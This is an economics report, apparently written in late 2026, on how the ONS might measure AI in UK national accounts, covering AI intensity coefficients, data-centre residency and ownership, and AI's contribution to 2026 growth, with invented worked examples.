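The obvious way to find out how much of a mixed product is AI is to ask companies. The UK government's 2026 questionnaire for AI companies asks for the approximate value of the AI products and services they imported in their last financial year. An earlier questionnaire from Ipsos, a polling company, asked what proportion of their AI-related turnover came from exports. Both ask about money, which an account has to measure, but they leave respondents to decide how much of a mixed product to count as AI. A company with £50 million in sales of accounting software that includes an AI assistant could honestly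 report anything from a small fraction of that amount to all of it.

The 2026 questionnaire describes imports as purchases from non-UK "customers or clients", which must be a slip for "suppliers". Some companies may therefore report their exports by mistake.

Buyers are harder to survey, because much of the AI they pay for is built into other products. For that reason, an expert group at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, concluded that direct questions to households cannot meaningfully measure general AI use. Businesses have purchase records, but these sort spending by accounting category, and a category such as "software subscriptions" doesn't show which subscriptions include AI.

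Questions about named technologies are easier to answer, and the answers show how much the definition of AI matters. In June 2026, 18% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used large language models, 12% used machine learning to process data and 6% used it to process images, according to the ONS. Counting only large language models would have roughly halved the ONS's overall figure of about 35%.

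Company accounts give audited revenue, but companies break it down to suit their managers and investors. A division called "cloud" may sell AI services alongside ordinary storage, and small companies often publish no revenue figure. Accounts work best for companies that sell almost nothing but AI, because the compiler hardly needs to estimate AI's share of their revenue.

Job adverts can help measure the AI that a firm builds for itself, since most of its cost is developers' pay. Suppose a bank pays its software developers £100 million a year to build systems, and 8% of its adverts for developers list machine learning skills. Applying that share to their pay gives an estimated AI labour cost of £8 million. But adverts show the skills a firm is hiring for, which may differ from those of its current staff. The true figure might be £3 million if the bank is just setting up an AI team, or it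 could be well above £8 million if the bank built a large team years ago and nobody leaves. Adverts may also list AI skills for jobs that only involve using a chatbot.

### The OECD's AI intensity coefficients

The OECD, working with the European Commission, has tried to avoid these problems by using data that many countries already have. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, take each country's total investment in an asset, mostly from the national accounts, and multiply it by an "AI intensity coefficient":

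AI investment in an asset = total investment in that asset × AI intensity coefficient

For computers, telecoms equipment, and software and databases, the coefficient is the number of AI patents divided by the number of patents in information and communications technology (ICT). For research and development, it is the average of AI's share of all patents and its share of all scientific publications. For the pay of ICT specialists, the coefficient should be the share of them who specialise in AI. No country-level count of AI specialists was available, so the OECD paper uses places on university courses with AI content instead.

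The method assumes that AI's share of software spending matches its share of software patents. If 15% of software patents concern AI, then 15% of the money spent on software counts as AI. There is little reason to expect the two shares to match, because a patent may protect a product with a million customers or nothing that anyone sells, and companies keep much of their AI work secret or publish it freely.

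The 2023 results for software and databases show what can go wrong. The last column is each estimate divided by its coefficient, except for Romania, where the alternative coefficient must be used.

| Country | AI patents as a share of ICT patents | AI software and databases, € billion | With alternative coefficients, € billion | All software and databases, € billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
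| Germany | 21% | 6.1 | 6.6 | about 30 |
| France | 21% | 18.9 | 13.7 | about 91 |
| Lithuania | 133% | 1.7 | 1.0 | about 1.3 |
| Romania | 0% | 0 | 1.4 | about 4.8 |

Lithuania appears to spend more on AI software than on all software. This can happen because the OECD identifies AI patents partly by keywords, separately from ICT patents, so a country can have more AI patents than ICT patents. Romania had no AI patents, so its estimate for AI software is zero. France and Germany have almost the same coefficient, so the threefold gap between their estimates comes almost entirely from their figures for total software investment.

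The alternative coefficients average the patent ratio with the estimated share of AI specialists. This gives a more believable result for Romania, but the estimate of AI software for Slovenia is zero because it has no AI patents and, on this measure, no AI specialists.

Fonteneau and colleagues estimate that AI investment across the EU was €257 billion in 2023, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. About half of this would not count as investment in the national accounts, mainly because it is pay for ICT specialists. Some of that pay is probably counted twice, since it is also part of the cost of software that firms write for themselves.

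The range is too narrow to show how uncertain the estimate is. The OECD paper produces it by raising and lowering each coefficient by a percentage based on how much that coefficient varies between countries. For data and equipment, the percentage is 25%. But the patent ratios have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.27, nearly as large as their average of 0.28, so moving the average by one standard deviation either way would give a range from almost zero to about double the average. Differences between countries are also a poor measure of the error in any one country's figure.

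The latest patents in the calculation date from 2021, before the launch of ChatGPT. The estimate for data and equipment fell in 2023, largely because AI's share of patents had fallen. That is hard to reconcile with what businesses were doing in the first full year of the chatbot boom.

AI Watch, an earlier European Commission project, also used national accounts data and estimated the EU's AI investment in 2020 at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion. Growth could not plausibly have raised that at least 16-fold in three years, so most of the gap must come from definitions and methods. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that their broad definition may produce higher figures than other studies, and that their results, which they describe as broad estimates, depend heavily on the coefficients.

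The OECD paper puts the UK figure for 2023 at €27.8 billion, covering research, software, computers and telecoms equipment. Software and databases make up €17.0 billion of this, or about £15 billion. The government's sector study puts the AI revenue of all UK AI companies that year at £14.2 billion. The two figures are compatible, because firms also import AI software and write their own, but the OECD figure looks high.

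The multiplication is sound, and the ONS will have to do something similar for any product that is only partly AI. The weakness is using patents to estimate the share. Even a modest survey of software suppliers would give better evidence, because it would at least cover sales.

### An invented economy with five AI totals

The table uses an invented economy with a GVA of £1,000 billion, in which four groups of products involve AI. A narrow definition of AI covers AI software and services. A broad one adds the hardware and computing that AI runs on, and the AI inside other equipment. Nobody knows the AI share of the mixed products, so the table includes results for 5% and 25%.

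| Invented figures, GVA in £ billion | Whole group | Narrow, 5% share | Narrow, 25% share | Broad, 5% share | Broad, 25% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI models and chatbots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other software with AI in it | 20 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Chips, servers and computing services | 10 | – | – | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Phones, vehicles and machines with AI inside | 15 | – | – | 0.75 | 3.75 |
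| **Total AI** | **46** | **2** | **6** | **3.25** | **12.25** |
| **Share of the economy** | **4.6%** | **0.2%** | **0.6%** | **0.3%** | **1.2%** |

The AI total ranges from £2 billion to £12.25 billion, although all four estimates describe the same firms selling the same things. Counting the full value of every product with any AI in it would give £46 billion. In this example, the share of a mixed product counted as AI matters more than the definition of AI. Raising the share from 5% to 25% at least triples the total, while moving from the narrow definition to the broad one at most roughly doubles it.

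The effect on growth could be even more misleading. Suppose software companies add AI assistants to their existing products in a single year at no extra charge, and the compilers respond by raising the AI share from 5% to 25%. Under the narrow definition, AI's GVA triples from £2 billion to £6 billion. The economy's total GVA doesn't change, because the GVA attributed to ordinary software falls by the same £4 billion. The ONS could publish a second series that holds the shares fixed, so that users can see how much of the growth comes from reclassifying old products.

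### Why new industry codes will not help soon

The ONS does not expect to use the revised industry classification, SIC 2026, before the 2031 Blue Book, whose latest fully balanced figures will probably be for 2029. The ONS should have published several rounds of its AI account by the time that edition appears.

Industry codes classify producers, so even a perfect set would not show how much of a single product, such as a spreadsheet, is AI. Product codes could help more, but the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts noted that the international product classification then in use did not mention AI. The group called for an update and for detailed questions about AI in business surveys. National estimates of AI investment under the 2025 rules may arrive before the new industry codes. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first estimates by 2029 or 2030, with tentative ones from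 some countries sooner.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

In the invented economy, most of the uncertainty comes from software that is only partly AI, so suppliers' records would help most. A supplier knows what it charged for the assistant before including it in the package, how many customers use it and how much computing it uses. If the assistant in the spreadsheet example used to cost £5 and now uses £1 of computing per customer, the AI share of the £25 package is 20% based on the old price and 4% based on the computing cost. The 4% is probably too low because it leaves out the cost of developing the assistant, and the 20% may be too high for customers who would never have paid the old price. The range is still wide, but it is based on suppliers' own records, and the ONS could collect the same figures from the few large suppliers that dominate the market.

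The ONS could also test its questions. It might randomly give half of a sample a narrow definition of AI and the other half a broad one, then compare the AI sales each half reports. Similar answers would suggest that respondents were ignoring the definition and relying on their own idea of AI. Follow-up interviews with a few firms, using their invoices, would show how accurate the answers were. The pilot of the Digital Economy Survey would be a good place to try this.

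If such work narrowed the estimate of the AI share of mixed products in the invented economy to between 8% and 12%, the narrow total would be £2.6 billion to £3.4 billion and the broad total £4.6 billion to £6.4 billion. Better data could not close the remaining gap between the two totals, because that gap comes from the choice of definition. Someone studying the software market would want the narrow total, and someone planning for chips and computing capacity would want the broad one.

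## What belongs to the UK when chips, models and owners are abroad

A solicitor in Bristol may use a chatbot that runs on chips from Taiwan in a London data centre and uses a model that an American company trained in Texas. Even if statisticians agreed that all of this was AI, they would still have to decide how much of it to count as British. The ONS lists residency and economic ownership among the difficulties it hopes to resolve in its work on the account.

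The residency rule assigns a producer to the country where its centre of economic interest lies, whatever the nationality of its owners. The Japanese-owned car factory in Sunderland and an American company's subsidiary in London are both UK producers. The economic owner of an asset is whoever bears its risks and is entitled to its benefits, who may not be the legal owner. If an airline leases a plane for most of its working life and bears the risk of running it, the plane counts as the airline's investment, even though a bank holds the title.

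Residency determines which country's GDP includes an activity, and economic ownership determines whose investment an asset counts as. For a factory, both rules usually give the same country. But a model can belong to a company in one country and run in another, without anyone shipping anything.

### Offices, models and servers in different countries

Suppose an American AI laboratory has a London subsidiary that pays its researchers £80 million a year and spends £20 million on rent and other inputs. It charges its parent these costs plus 10%, or £110 million. The subsidiary is resident in the UK, so the UK accounts show £110 million of exported research and £90 million of GVA. The investment in the resulting model and any later income from it appear in the US accounts if the parent owns the model, and in the UK accounts if the subsidiary does.

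The group sets the price of this trade itself. If it charged costs plus 30%, UK GVA would be £110 million, with the same people doing the same work. Because trade within multinationals is hard to observe, the Department for Business and Trade commissioned research on it. *Estimating UK Intra-firm Trade* (Pilgrim, 2026) approached the problem with firm-level data and large language models.

Two correct descriptions of Google DeepMind show how residency and nationality differ. The government's sector study includes it as a dedicated AI company in the UK. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, lists it among the laboratories that American companies control.

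When the translation agency in Leeds pays £100 to a Californian provider, it imports a computer service, even if the model runs on servers in Slough. Suppose the provider's UK subsidiary owns those servers and charges its parent £40 for running the model. The UK then imports £100 of AI and exports £40 of computing, and the subsidiary's GVA is £40 minus the cost of its electricity and other inputs. The cost of training the model doesn't appear as UK investment, because the parent owns the model.

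If a British company trains its model in Cambridge and serves it from rented servers in Norway, the model is UK investment and the subscriptions are UK output, but the server rent is an import. If an American group later buys the company and moves the model to a US subsidiary, future income from the model will count in American GDP, even if the researchers stay in Cambridge.

Cloud companies also shift work between data centres, so it can be hard to know which country's servers produced a given answer. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a working draft of the new international rules on digital activity, acknowledges this difficulty but expects spending to be easier to track. It also suggests checking that a country's exports of cloud computing minus its imports equal what it produces minus what it uses.

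The check works well for a country with no data centres, because its businesses must import any cloud computing they buy. It is weaker for the UK, which both buys and sells cloud computing. If the UK produced £10 billion and used £14 billion, net imports would be £4 billion. That could mean imports of £4 billion and no exports, or imports of £12 billion and exports of £8 billion.

Under the draft's rule for servers, a British bank with a long-term contract for its own dedicated server in a Dublin data centre is the server's economic owner if the bank bears the operating risk. The server then counts as UK investment, and the bank imports only the hosting. If the bank instead rents the same capacity by the hour, it imports a computing service and makes no investment.

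### One data centre, from site to service

The ONS article on data centres, published on 24 August 2026, follows a centre through each stage of its life. The costs end up in these places:

| Stage | Cost or income | Where it appears | What else is in that category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site preparation | Architects, surveyors, land clearance | Investment in other buildings and structures, if the project goes ahead | Other non-residential building |
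| | Legal fees for buying the land | Costs of ownership transfer | Fees on other property |
| Construction | Building work, wiring, cooling | Output of the construction industry, as "private industrial new work", and the owner's investment in buildings | Factories and warehouses |
| Fitting out | Servers, storage, networking | Investment in information and communications equipment, and imports if they come from abroad | Computers and network equipment in any business |
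| | Back-up generators, standalone racks | Investment in other machinery | Machinery in any industry |
| Operation | Electricity, water, routine repairs | Intermediate consumption | The owner's other running costs |
| | Sales of hosting and computing | Output and GVA, and exports if the customer is abroad | The owner's other sales |
| | New servers, major refurbishment | Investment again | As in fitting out |

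The construction work appears twice because the production and expenditure approaches to GDP each include it. The two entries can fall in different quarters because construction output counts work when the builder does it, while investment counts the owner's progress payments. If a builder does £20 million of work in March and the owner pays in April, the output belongs to the first quarter and the investment to the second. Construction output covers only Great Britain, while investment includes Northern Ireland.

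If an American parent company sends its UK subsidiary £1 billion to build a data centre, the ONS records the money separately from the building, as foreign direct investment in the balance of payments, which covers the UK's transactions with other countries. (Investment is direct if the investor holds at least 10% of the subsidiary's voting power; below that, it is portfolio investment.) The funding is not part of GDP. Company announcements tend to call both the funding and the building "investment", and adding the two together counts the same project twice.

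### Why the ONS cannot separate data centres

The ONS classifies a property company's data centre under real estate. One centre can have several owners. In a "co-location" centre, a specialist operator typically owns the building, power supply and cooling, while tenants bring their own servers. If the operator's main business is property and its tenants are a bank and a retailer, the ONS will divide the centre between real estate, finance and retail.

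Leasing can also change which company counts as the owner. Under a financial lease, the ONS counts servers as an investment by the company using them, which bears the risks. Under an operational lease, they remain an investment by the company that leases them out. Identical servers can therefore appear under different industries, depending on the type of lease.

This affects outside analysts who try to find AI in the published tables. Allas (2026), in *AI and growth*, sorted UK investment into 620 combinations of industry and asset according to how likely each was to involve AI. Allas put buildings owned by most industries outside computing and data services in the "unlikely" group. That is sensible for offices and shops, but it puts a property company's data centre there too. A new definition tripled the ONS's own figure for digital infrastructure to £11.2 billion for 2025, but Stan (2026),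 in *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site*, points out that it also misses data centres filed under real estate.

The new industry codes won't help, and neither will tracing servers through the trade figures, because customs records don't show which imported computers went to data centres.

Even the number of data centres is uncertain. The energy department counted 239 in 2024, leaving out those that companies run only for themselves. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, counted 266 that year. *The UK Has 602 Data Centres* (Illingworth, 2026) gives a figure more than twice as high, which probably reflects a broader definition more than new building.

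The ONS may be closer to a solution than its article suggests. Its business register gives individual sites their own industry codes, so a property company's data centre can be coded as data processing and hosting even though the company answers surveys as a whole. The country has a few hundred commercial data centres, so the ONS could use the register to find their owners and ask each for separate figures on those sites. It would also have to ask tenants about their servers, which are likely to be worth more than the buildings.

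### An invented £1 billion data centre

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga estimate that server racks account for 67% of the cost of an American AI data centre, electrical systems 12%, cooling 8%, the building 5%, land 3% and other items 5%. At those shares, a hypothetical £1 billion centre in the UK would include £670 million of servers, £300 million of building work and other equipment, and £30 million of land.

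Land does not count as investment in the national accounts, because nobody produced it, so investment is £970 million, ignoring taxes and the fees for buying the land. If the operator imports all the servers and half of the electrical and cooling systems, for a total of £770 million, UK GDP in the building year rises by the remaining £200 million, a fifth of the headline figure. This is what British builders, manufacturers and installers add, assuming their own inputs are British.

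Suppose the centre, once running, earns £500 million a year from renting out computing power and spends £50 million on electricity, repairs and other inputs. Its GVA is then £450 million a year, more than double the boost to GDP from building it. The £500 million is a deliberately cautious figure. At the prices cloud companies advertised in October 2025, a fully used centre of this size would earn roughly £1.5 billion to £2.2 billion, but large customers negotiate discounts and some servers stand idle.

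The second column below shows how the figures change if the servers belong to an American company with no UK subsidiary or branch. The UK operator charges that company £130 million a year for space, power and cooling.

| Invented figures, £ million | UK-resident operator owns everything | US-resident company owns the servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK investment in the building year | 970 | 300 |
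| UK imports in the building year | 770 | 100 |
| **UK GDP in the building year** | **200** | **200** |
| Operator's sales, per year | 500 | 130 |
| Operator's inputs, per year | 50 | 50 |
| **Operator's GVA, per year** | **450** | **80** |

The draft international rules treat the second case as an export of hosting services and assign the investment in the servers to the owner's country. The same machines would pass through customs in both cases, so statisticians have to remove the foreign-owned ones from the import figures. UK GDP is the same in both cases in the year of construction, because the servers add nothing to UK production until someone uses them. In later years, the second case generates less than a fifth as much UK GVA as the first.

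Large American cloud companies usually operate through UK subsidiaries. If a subsidiary owns the servers, the owner is a UK resident and the first column applies, even though the subsidiary's profits belong to Americans.

Those profits make up most of the GVA. Suppose the centre pays £10 million a year in wages, the servers last five years and everything else lasts twenty. Wear and obsolescence then cost £149 million a year, leaving £291 million as profit before tax and interest. UK GDP includes all of this profit, but gross national income, which measures what a country's residents earn, leaves out the profit that belongs to the American parent. The UK would keep the wages, any tax on the profits, and whatever its own suppliers earn.

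The example also depends on how long AI servers last. The ONS gives data centre servers the same working life as other computer hardware. If AI servers last only three years, replacing them costs £223 million a year instead of £134 million. GDP doesn't deduct this cost, so a country that keeps importing replacement servers can look better off than it is.

If the centre's customers used to rent from another British centre, the new one also raises GDP by less than its £450 million of GVA, because the other centre loses their business.

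### How much imports reduce the boom's contribution

Investment figures alone made the American boom's contribution to GDP look much larger than it was in 2025. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga calculate that spending on computers, related equipment and software added more than 1 percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter. After deducting imports of technology products, the contribution was almost 0.3 points. This net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, when deducting imports made less difference. The figures cover all such technology, not just AI.

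The first-quarter deduction may be too large. Computer imports grew at an annualised rate of 236%, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 104%. If importers were stockpiling computers, the accounts would count them as an addition to inventories, and subtracting them from equipment investment would exaggerate the drag.

The paper puts technology's average contribution over the three quarters at about 20% of US growth, though its rounded quarterly figures imply nearer 15%. Both figures are far below claims that AI spending accounted for nearly all US growth. In a widely repeated calculation, the economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of the year to information processing equipment and software, but foreign factories met a large part of that demand.

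Investment less imports still leaves out the services that existing data centres sell. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga also summed the value added in computer manufacturing, data services and computer systems design, and found that it contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second. That was about 40% of growth in the first half, compared with a little under 30% on the investment measure. But these industries also do much work unrelated to AI.

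US goods imports reached a record $365 billion in October 2026. *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects this record to the president's push for AI dominance.

The closest UK figure is the £4.7 billion increase in imports of computers and communications equipment between 2024 and 2025. That would have equipped seven of the invented £1 billion centres if it had all been servers, but it also included office computers and phones. The figure is in current prices, so some of the increase may reflect higher prices. The increase did not lower UK GDP by £4.7 billion, because the imported goods also count as investment or other spending.

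Imported hardware is also easier to find than imported AI services, because a server crosses the border once and has a customs code. AI services arrive continuously over the internet, and the ONS has to estimate them from surveys. The questionnaire for the UK government's *AI Sector Study 2026* is only for AI companies, so it would miss the American AI that banks and solicitors buy.

### AI made in the UK, used in the UK or owned by the UK

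People who want an AI account disagree about what it should show. BEA plans to measure the AI that a country makes, while economists interested in productivity care more about the AI that its firms use, wherever it comes from. AI production in the UK can fall while AI use rises, for example if British firms switch from a British supplier to a cheaper American one and use more AI as a result.

In the earlier invented example of business software, the UK produced £800 million of AI output, imported £700 million and exported £200 million, so its AI use was £1,300 million. A minister could use the production figure to see how much British AI activity there was to support jobs and pay taxes, and the use figure to see how heavily the country relied on AI. Imports supplied about half of that use. If foreign suppliers raised their prices by 20% and customers kept buying the same amount, the imports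 would cost an extra £140 million a year.

The ONS has little reason to choose between production and use, because a supply and use table contains both. It describes the planned account as one possible way to track "AI-related investment, production and use across the economy", which suggests it intends to cover both. It should label them clearly and avoid a single "AI total", because adding £800 million to £1,300 million would double-count any AI that the UK both makes and uses.

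Neither figure shows who owns the AI, and ownership has become a political question. Reuters reported in August that Andy Burnham's team had signalled more emphasis on British ownership and "tech sovereignty", and less on the previous government's US-centred approach. According to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, the government's £1.1 billion plan is about national control of critical digital resources. A data centre that an American company owns through a UK subsidiary raises UK production but doesn't give the UK more control.

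To illustrate this contrast, Illingworth says that the UK has more data centres than any country except the US but owns none of the 100 most used AI tools. The evidence for the second claim is limited. The ranking covers only consumer apps, not chip design or AI for businesses. It also combines two overlapping lists, which leaves 81 products, and Illingworth could not trace 14 of them to a headquarters, so some could be British. Still, hosting AI is different from owning it, and an account of production would mainly show the hosting.

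The ONS could show ownership by dividing UK production between British-controlled and foreign-controlled companies. It already publishes statistics on foreign-controlled businesses and recently switched to a commercial data source that captures more of them, although the switch creates a break in the series at 2020. The split would be informative for AI. The OECD's *The role of multinational enterprises in the United Kingdom* reports that foreign-owned firms rely more on imported inputs and export more of their output than other firms do, so a mostly foreign-owned AI industry could have high sales and fairly modest value added.

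Confidentiality rules would limit the detail the ONS could publish about ownership. If two or three American groups own most of the UK's AI computing capacity, a separate line for foreign-owned computing could reveal their individual results, which official statisticians are not allowed to disclose. The ONS might have to publish ownership figures only for broad groups of products.

Ownership is also an imperfect guide to control. A British-owned data centre might run an American model under licence for British hospitals. The centre's value added would count as UK production by a UK-owned company, but the American developer might be able to withdraw the model. The government would have to read the licence to find out how exposed the hospitals were to that risk.

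## Is AI already driving UK growth?

UK GDP grew by 0.2% over the last nine months of 2025, then by 1.8% over the first nine months of 2026. Over the second period, the "computer programming, consultancy and related activities" industry, which includes many AI companies, grew by about 12%. AI has probably helped the upturn, but the output of AI companies probably explains well under half of it. The published figures do not show how much AI has raised output in the rest of the economy.

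| Growth on the previous quarter, 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP, first estimate | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| GDP, latest estimate | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Computer programming and consultancy | 3.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |

The latest GDP figures come from the ONS (2026) bulletin released on 12 November. The first two figures for computer programming date from August. Reuters reported the 3.8%, and *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (ONS, 2026) gave the 3.7%. In September the ONS revised overall services growth for the second quarter from 0.5% to 0.6%, so the figure for computer programming may have changed too.

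The November bulletin calls computer programming the largest driver of GDP growth across 2026. It adds that "many of the businesses reporting the largest increases in turnover" do work related to AI and cloud computing. But the ONS says the way it collects data makes it "difficult for us to quantify the exact impact" of this work on turnover.

This is real evidence that AI is involved, but it is imprecise. A consultancy that installs both chatbots and payroll systems does AI-related work, even if its growth came from payroll. Cloud computing also includes plenty of work unrelated to AI, such as moving a retailer's stock records onto rented servers.

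### What one industry adds to growth

An industry's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its weight in the economy multiplied by its own growth:

contribution = share of the economy × growth of the industry

Information and communication, the sector that includes computer programming, telecoms, broadcasting and publishing, supplied almost half of the 0.4% growth first reported for the second quarter, according to Reuters. That is a little under 0.2 percentage points. The sector grew by 2.7%, so it must make up about 7% of the economy (0.19 divided by 2.7). Because the published figures are rounded, its share could be between 6% and 8%.

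In the third quarter the sector grew by 2.1%. With a weight of 7%, it added about 0.15 percentage points, or roughly a fifth of the 0.7% growth in GDP. The ONS lists administrative and support services first among the largest contributors. They grew by 4.1%, mainly because of rental and leasing, after shrinking in the second quarter. In the first quarter, the largest contributions within services came from professional services and from wholesale and retail, according to *UK National Accounts 1st Quarter 2026*, a summary by the trade association MTA.

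AI companies make up only part of each of these industries. Suppose computer programming makes up 3% of the economy (an invented weight), so that its 4.4% growth adds 0.13 percentage points to GDP growth. If AI companies are a quarter of the industry and grew by 12%, they added 0.09 points, and the other companies added the rest. The industry's contribution is an upper bound on what its AI companies added directly, as long as the other companies did not shrink. If the others shrank by 1%, the AI companies must have grown by about 21% and added 0.15 points, more than the industry's total.

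Sandra Horsfield, an economist at the bank Investec, calculated that AI accounted for 0.2 of the 0.7 percentage points of growth in the third quarter, as reported by Young (2026) in *UK economy grows 0.7 per cent in third quarter*. The whole information and communication sector seems to have added the same amount or slightly less. Her figure could still be right if AI companies in other industries also grew quickly. British manufacturers of computer, electronic and optical products, for instance, raised their output by 4.6%. But 0.2 points is near the highest contribution from AI companies that the output figures allow. AI's effect on GDP could be smaller or larger, because it also depends on what happens at the firms that use AI.

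A thematic account would replace the upper bound with an estimate that also covers the AI banks and retailers make for themselves. But figures for 2026 might not appear until about 2028. If the first edition is in current prices, its figure for AI's growth will not be directly comparable with the 0.7%, which excludes inflation. The account also could not show how much the economy would have grown without AI.

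### Turnover in place of value added

Another reason to treat the growth of computer programming with care is that the ONS does not know what each industry spent on inputs in recent quarters. It therefore uses turnover and output as a stand-in for value added, assuming that each industry still spends the same proportion of its output on inputs as it did in 2024.

AI could easily have changed that proportion. Take a hypothetical software company in Manchester that had a turnover of £100 million in 2024 and spent £40 million on inputs, so its GVA was £60 million. By 2026 its turnover is £112 million, but it now pays more for foreign AI models and computing power, and its inputs have risen to £50 million. Its GVA is £62 million, an increase of 3%. If the company is typical of its industry, the early estimate would put its GVA at £67 million, an increase of 12%. (The example ignores price changes.)

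The same assumption affects the companies that buy AI. The Leeds agency had no inputs before it took out its £100 subscription. With unchanged sales, its GVA should fall from £1,000 to £900. But if its industry also had no inputs in 2024, the early estimate would leave the agency's GVA at £1,000. The estimate would also count a UK supplier's £100 in full, so GDP would come out at £1,100 instead of £1,000. Until the ONS has data on inputs, the spread of AI subscriptions can look like growth even when nobody is producing more translations.

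If AI lets firms spend less on outside lawyers or freelance designers, their inputs fall and the early estimate instead understates their GVA. A price index that misses improvements in software would also understate growth. Nobody yet knows which of these errors is largest. The ONS compares its output figures with those from the income and expenditure approaches, but it gives priority to the output figures in the two most recent quarters because they contain the most data.

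Later revisions could be larger than the disputed 0.2 percentage points of growth that Horsfield attributes to AI. The ONS's first estimate of a quarter's growth differs from the one published three years later by an average of 0.27 points, up or down. The ONS first put growth in the second quarter of 2025 at 0.3%, and now puts it at zero.

The ONS has so far revised its estimate of UK growth in the second quarter of 2026 up by 0.1 percentage points. It gives several reasons, including late survey replies, new VAT data and updated industry weights. The revision does not appear to be due to AI, since construction growth was revised from 0.3% to 0.8%, a larger change than for services.

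Revisions may well change how much computer programming contributed to UK growth, but they are unlikely to show that the industry was not growing, given three quarters in a row of growth near 4%.

A thematic account would be most useful if the ONS collected separate data on what AI producers buy. The account would then show how much of the industry's extra turnover stayed in the UK as value added and how much went to foreign suppliers. If the ONS assumed that AI producers use inputs in the same proportion as other software companies, the account would repeat the problem.

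### Computer hardware in 2026

The investment figures for the second quarter gave the clearest support to the view that AI's effects are visible in the data. Spending on plant and machinery reached £22.1 billion, just below a record set in early 2022 because of the timing of tax breaks. An ONS spokesperson told Reuters that spending was strong particularly because of computer hardware, but also because of government purchases of weapons systems. Andrew Wishart, an economist at the bank Berenberg, thought the figures suggested that building computing power for AI had boosted business investment.

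The Bank of England takes a similar but more cautious view. According to EconoTimes' *UK GDP Growth Reaches 0.7% as Computer Programming Output Rises* (2026), the Bank said in November that demand for AI had partly supported business investment and services sold between companies. The Bank expects that support to fade.

In the third quarter, business investment grew by 0.4%, down from 1.7% in the second quarter on the first estimate. Total investment, including the government's, grew by 1.7% in the third quarter, but the ONS named other machinery and transport equipment as the main drivers, not computers. The total also includes £1 billion that the ONS added to bring its three measures of GDP into line. A few large deliveries of servers can shift the figures from one quarter to the next, so one quarter's slowdown doesn't show that the AI build-out has ended. In any case, much of the hardware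 is imported, which removes most of its direct effect on GDP in the year of purchase.

### The redefinition of digital infrastructure

Commentators have also cited a rise in "digital infrastructure" investment over a much longer period, from £6.3 billion in 2019 to about £11.6 billion in 2024. City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned* includes the 2019 figure. Both figures use a broader definition, which the ONS set out in August 2026 in research it says should not be used for policy.

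The ONS's headline measure counts only telecoms companies' investment in structures such as cables and masts. The broader measure also covers the data processing and hosting industry, and adds a share of both industries' spending on buildings, computers, telecoms equipment and software. The ONS chose those shares after consulting stakeholders and expects to revise them. For 2025, the headline measure is £3.6 billion and the broader one is £11.2 billion. The extra £7.6 billion was already in the investment figures under other headings, so changing the definition doesn't affect GDP.

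The figures from 2019 to 2024 all use the broader definition, so spending did increase over that period, although the figures are not adjusted for inflation. Between 2019 and 2023, digital infrastructure investment rose by 51%, compared with 19% for business investment as a whole.

But much of the £5.3 billion increase has little to do with AI. The yearly changes reported by the ONS imply that about half of it had happened by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. A great deal of the money went on broadband. The communications regulator, Ofcom, estimates that telecoms providers invested £6.8 billion in their fixed networks in 2024, 77% of it in full fibre. Software accounts for about half of the increase since 2019, and the ONS suggests that this may partly reflect telecoms companies running their networks on software instead of specialised equipment.

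Investment in computer hardware, the part that seems most closely tied to AI, rose by 54.6% in 2025 to its highest level since 2006. The ONS thinks data centre expansion is the likely reason. But hardware made up only £0.7 billion of the £11.2 billion, and digital infrastructure investment as a whole fell by 4.0% that year.

These totals also have gaps where AI investment might be largest. They leave out computer programming, whose output has grown fast in 2026, and data centres that property companies own. They stop at 2025, so they cannot explain growth in 2026.

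The ONS cites industry figures of £1.75 billion a year for current investment in data centres, with a forecast of £10 billion by 2029. The current amount is less than 0.1% of GDP. Even if it doubled within a year and British firms supplied everything, the increase would add less than 0.1 percentage points to that year's growth.

### How much of the investment recovery is AI

The economist Tera Allas has made the most careful attempt to find AI in the investment figures. Allas's answer to whether AI is driving them is "We can't tell". Business investment grew by 3.7% a year in the two years to mid-2026, after 0.5% a year in the two years before. Allas sorted investment by its likely link to AI. The results below cover 2022 to 2025, exclude housing and are adjusted for inflation.

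| Link to AI | Growth per year, 2022 to 2025 | Part of the total increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable | 13.7% | about 13% |
| Possible | 6.4% | about two thirds |
| Unlikely | 0.6% | the remaining fifth |

Investment closest to AI grew fastest, and it sped up sharply after growing by 1.7% a year between 2019 and 2022. This is what one would expect if AI mattered. But the "probable" group was only 2.6% of non-housing investment in 2025, and even that includes ordinary software and computers. AI's share of the increase could therefore be anywhere from less than 13% to about 80%, depending on how much of the "possible" group is AI.

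Allas concludes that it would be premature to say AI is driving the recovery in a major way. That seems right, and the effect on GDP is smaller still. Investment averaged 18.8% of GDP over the two years to mid-2026, so the "probable" group was less than 0.5% of GDP. Growing at 13.7% a year, that group would add less than 0.07 percentage points to annual GDP growth before subtracting imports. If everything in the "possible" group were AI as well, the two together would add at most about 0.4 points. These limits apply to spending on the assets, not to what firms later produce with them.

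A thematic account could narrow this range more than any other in the debate, because the "possible" group is large mainly for lack of detail. Software is the biggest difficulty, and estimating the AI share of each industry's software would split most of the group into AI and everything else. The account would also set imports against the investment. It could not show why a company invested or what it gave up to do so. A bank may buy new servers for AI or to replace worn-out ones, and it may have paid for them by postponing a new branch.

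### The productivity "boom"

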